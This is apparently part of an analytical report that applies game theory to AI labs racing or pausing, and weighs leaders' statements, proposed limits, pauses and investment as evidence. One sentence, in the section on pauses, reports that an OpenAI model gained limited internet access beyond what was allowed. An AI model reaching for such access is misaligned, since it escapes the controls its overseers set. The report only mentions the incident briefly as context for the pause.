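Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models rivals who differ in how much they want to win. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with a more powerful technology has a better chance of winning it.

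A player with tighter restrictions than a rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening them to match, so in a stable outcome all players have the same restrictions, however differently they value the prize. Loosening restrictions beyond that shared level does add to the risk, and the player that values the prize most, relative to the harm of catastrophe, has the strongest reason to do it anyway. If that player has no reason to loosen further, neither does anyone else, so its preferences alone determine how tight lasting restrictions can be.

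Polborn's numerical example has two players, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. A player whose technology is 10 percent more powerful than the other's wins 57 percent of the time. If both players think catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good, the lowest risk they can sustain is 6.7 percent. If both think it is 100 times as bad, they can keep the risk down to 0.7 percent. If one player holds each view, the lowest risk they can sustain is again 6.7 percent, and making the more cautious player even more cautious would not lower it.

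Both players with the ratio of 10 would be better off under mutual restraint than at that 6.7 percent risk, where each expects about −0.02 on a scale where catastrophe is worth −1. If both kept to a safe level, each would have an even chance of a prize worth 0.1 and would expect 0.05. Mutual restraint would not last, however, because each would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. If small advantages were more decisive, so that a 10 percent more powerful technology won 95 percent of the time, the lowest lasting risk would be 42 percent.

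These are the best outcomes that can last without an enforceable agreement. The outcome in which everyone chooses the loosest possible restrictions is also always stable, because no player can then reduce the danger by tightening only its own.

Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two rivals, as long as no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With five players instead of two, the risk in the first example falls from 6.7 to 4.5 percent, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives the opposite result. Firms in that model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on whether safety mainly means accepting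 limits on a technology or paying for research.

In the later model, firms race once there are more than a certain number of them, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. They do so for much the same reason as the states in Tan's model. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower pace should lead its rivals to slow down too.

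### Errors that spoil the calculation

Most of the common errors are visible in the inputs or in the way the answer responds to them.

- Some calculations compare racing with holding back alone. The sign is that a worse catastrophe doesn't weaken the case for racing.
- Others treat waiting as free, as Roussel and colleagues do. The preference for restraint then doesn't depend on k.
- If there is no figure for the risk after a pause, the calculation probably assumes that restraint removes all the danger. This would lower the confident developer's threshold from 31 to 7 percent.
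- A calculation that judges a pause by the test for a permanent stop contains neither d nor r. It would put the present-focused developer's threshold at 71 percent instead of 29.
- A negative value for restraint usually means that the calculation forces developers to go ahead after the pause. For the future-focused developer at 25 percent, this mistake gives −0.23 instead of 0.
- Yearly and total risks are easy to confuse. A risk of 2 percent a year adds up to 18 percent over ten years, so it is wrong to compare the yearly figure with a threshold for the whole transition to advanced AI.
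- A very large k may come from assuming that humanity is otherwise safe. If other dangers bring a constant 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the expected future without advanced AI is about 100 years, not millions. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting for such background risk, along with two other errors, greatly reduces the estimated value of preventing extinction.

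## Checking the result against what developers say and do

The three invented developers had known inputs, but outsiders have to infer a real developer's inputs from what its leaders say and what the company does. Much of that evidence fits more than one of the three games.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier. A few days earlier, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry and accused his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives".

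Amodei wants AI development to slow down. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and hopes it would gain a year or two. In the first of his plan's three steps, which Anthropic committed to immediately and alone, outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees. The second step would limit speed and requires coordination among companies in democratic countries. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian states. In September, he was asking for a joint slowdown, and Anthropic had not yet offered to slow down on its own. He adds that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The lack of a signed agreement is therefore poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

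Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collects other company heads' responses. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Earlier in the year he had suggested that competitors get a week or two to review each new model. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that pacing would be well worth it but did not mean stopping. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman also told Fortune the industry should put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a pact between companies.

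Altman's remark comes closest to the inequality because he weighs the losses from delay against the benefit. But a mild slowdown needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be preferable. If the slowdown lost 2 percent of the value of going ahead and k were 1, a developer who put the risk from racing at 10 percent would prefer the slowdown as long as it brought the risk below about 9.2 percent.

Hassabis had already gone further in an interview at Davos in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. The question was close to a choice between mutual restraint and mutual racing, although it did not specify how long the pause would last. Nobody expected every other company and country to pause, so his answer did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

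In the same month, Amodei (2026) explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* why he doubted that restraint could be mutual. He argued that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop. Like other versions of the "others will carry on" argument, this does not show whether he would prefer a pause by everyone.

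Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown. According to Huamani, he says each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace safe training requires, and faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. If he is right, coordination would hardly reduce the risk, so r is close to q and Meta is probably in a deadlock. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same argument if it hoped to catch up while others slowed down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most developers use, also says market forces are enough.

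Developers gain less public goodwill by opposing a safety measure than by supporting it, so their opposition may be more sincere than their support. But opposition can also please investors and a president who blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. If Meta can build models as advanced as its rivals', a voluntary slowdown requires Meta to agree too.

Many employees want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other leading companies signed an open letter on pacing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises it for distinguishing between preparing for a future slowdown and demanding one now. Even someone who currently prefers racing could sign such a letter, because their estimate of the risk from racing might later rise above their threshold.

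### Proposals for limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough.

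Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

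Like the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the proposal sets no fixed length, so it could delay nobody or become a permanent stop. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone sets the first limit, no developer can estimate r or d for the proposal. Companies could easily accept a limit beyond anything they could build in the next few years.

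According to the post, OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This compares a permanent stop with a certain loss of control, and almost anyone would prefer the stop. Racing carries a chance of success as well as a chance of catastrophe, and we can't tell from this sentence how large a chance of losing control OpenAI would accept before it preferred a permanent stop to a race.

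On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is essentially the same measure, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward. Kaplan says a complete pacing system would have to deal with these drawbacks, which would make it stricter, so his criticism need not be resistance to limits.

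An estimate by Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, supports his concern. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models did overall. If that held for the leading companies under a limit, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23, or between 16 and 34 using Ivanov's range of 35 to 75 percent. Even a strict limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress rather than pause it. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to these companies, particularly if they respond to a limit by putting all their effort into the later stages of training.

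Amodei published his second essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He wants a law that makes companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days. We would expect a developer that prefers mutual restraint but cannot count on its rivals to ask for a longer legal wait than it adopts alone. But asking for a law commits the company to little while Congress seems unlikely to pass it, so Anthropic's support for a specific bill with a wait of that length would be better evidence.

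In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he is comparing a stop with careful development at a slower pace, not with an all-out race. Suppose careful development carries a 2 percent risk, a race carries the 25 percent he has stated, and k is 10. Careful development is then better than a permanent stop, which is much better than a race. He can therefore reject a stop and still strongly prefer mutual restraint, so his statement does not necessarily put him in a deadlock.

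### Pauses, dropped promises and investment

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which Kaplan told Time made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cite this decision against it.

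The decision damages trust in Anthropic's promises, but it does not show which game the company is in. Holding back while a rival races is the worst outcome in all three games, so any developer has a reason to escape a promise to hold back alone. A developer's promise to pause if all its rivals paused would be different. Only a developer in a deadlock would want to escape that promise because it preferred mutual racing to mutual restraint.

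OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying the second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

If these pauses counted as holding back alone, as the tables define it, no developer in any of the three games would have chosen them. More probably, OpenAI judged a short interruption worthwhile in itself because it could repair its security and avoid another accident. Under the inequality, such a pause needs to reduce the risk only slightly. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year, an 11-day delay reduces the value of going ahead by about half a percent, ignoring any advantage rivals gain. With k at 1 and a racing risk of 10 percent,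 the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 9.8 percent. A one-year pause would have to lower it to about 3.5 percent. OpenAI's conduct in September is therefore consistent with rejecting a one-year pause, even one that every developer joined.

Anthropic's latest delay is longer, at least six weeks. The company has moved the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that the company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to safety projects. Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* as calling the six weeks "very substantial".

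The delay is better evidence than a speech, because the company gives up time and the work of skilled people. Outsiders can't tell how much it gives up, since they can't check when training would otherwise have begun. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen sharply the week before, but if a delay raises a company's value, a developer in a deadlock could also choose to delay.

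Meanwhile the companies keep investing. Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $81 billion, and OpenAI continues to build more capable models. Since all three games can end with everyone racing, this investment doesn't show that either company prefers a race.

Investment can change a developer's preferences. A company that has borrowed heavily or promised its shareholders rapid growth loses more from each month of delay, which lowers d and raises its threshold. Amodei seems to have had something similar in mind in January, when he called the trillions of dollars a year at stake "the trap" (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). He meant that AI is so valuable that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. Developers that would accept a mutual pause today may no longer want one after several more years of building data centres.

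### Sceptical and charitable readings

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' public letters, doubts that Amodei should have a large say in how fast the industry moves. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf would raise the same concern even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

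Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and leading others to race too, whatever good it does by setting an example on safety. He thinks we should judge Anthropic's preference by what it does when safety puts it at a disadvantage, and says it sometimes does the right thing then and sometimes doesn't.

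The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei warns of danger to protect his market position or slow his competitors. She thinks he is close to the technology, feels obliged to describe what he expects, and concedes where he could be wrong. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, while under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. This argument describes the assurance problem, but it is also a charitable explanation of OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI benefits if people believe it.

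Sceptics often confuse two motives that lead to different rankings of the outcomes. A company that talks about restraint only for publicity may be in a deadlock and hope that no restraint follows. A company that wants to protect its lead may prefer mutual restraint, because a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order reduces the danger and leaves it in front. Its support for that kind of slowdown is selfish but real, and rivals could make an agreement with it if they found the terms acceptable.

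A company's statements alone cannot settle whether it prefers mutual restraint. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it does. A company that prefers restraint has a 90 percent chance of calling for a joint slowdown, but one that doesn't still has a 60 percent chance, because staff and the public are demanding some response. Hearing the call then raises the observer's estimate that the company prefers restraint only from 50 to 60 percent.

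### Acts that would reveal the ranking

A developer could accept a burdensome limit that takes effect only once its rivals accept it too. It would then not risk holding back alone, and its choice would be between mutual racing and mutual restraint. In the rankings used earlier, moving from racing to restraint would raise its outcome from 2 to 3 in a prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 4 in an assurance game, but lower it from 3 to 2 in a deadlock. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, with the promise taking effect on the day that OpenAI, Google and Meta made the same promise and let outsiders check it.

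Such an offer is informative only if the rivals might accept. The present-focused developer in the earlier example prefers racing to a pause by 0.16 when the racing risk is 10 percent. If the good publicity from an offer were worth 0.02, this developer would make the offer insincerely whenever it thought the chance of acceptance was below about 12 percent. At a racing risk of 25 percent, it prefers racing by only 0.03, so it would make the insincere offer whenever it thought that chance was below about 64 percent. An offer that rivals are close to accepting is therefore much better evidence than one they have already dismissed.

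The limit also has to restrict the developer that accepts it. A company's favouring only limits that preserve its position suggests that it is protecting a lead. Amodei's preference for a waiting period, which may leave the order of developers unchanged, fits Karpf's suspicion, but it also fits Amodei's stated fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. If Anthropic agreed to a ceiling that was likely to end its lead, protecting that lead could not be its motive.

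The table shows what we would expect from a developer in each game.

| Act | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while rivals race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for joint restraint | If it brings goodwill | Yes | Yes |
| Oppose joint restraint | Yes | Perhaps, hoping others will slow down anyway | No |
| Accept a costly limit once rivals accept it | No, unless it expects them to refuse | Yes, though it may plan to cheat | Yes |
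| Keep to the limit when cheating would go unnoticed | No | No | Yes, if it trusts its rivals |

Outsiders cannot observe the last of these acts directly, but they can see whether a company makes cheating harder for itself. A developer in an assurance game gains its rivals' confidence by closing its own loopholes and loses nothing, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma would rather inspect others than be inspected. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, which is slight evidence that they are in an assurance game. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could report a breach to rival companies without the developer's permission.

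Companies can also build confidence through small exchanges. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures in return. Each company gave the other useful information without a law or contract requiring it. Neither had to slow down, however, so the exchange is better evidence that they can reciprocate than that they want restraint. Exchanging short, verified delays, with each company lengthening its own wait after the other had done so, would test whether they want restraint without setting either back much.
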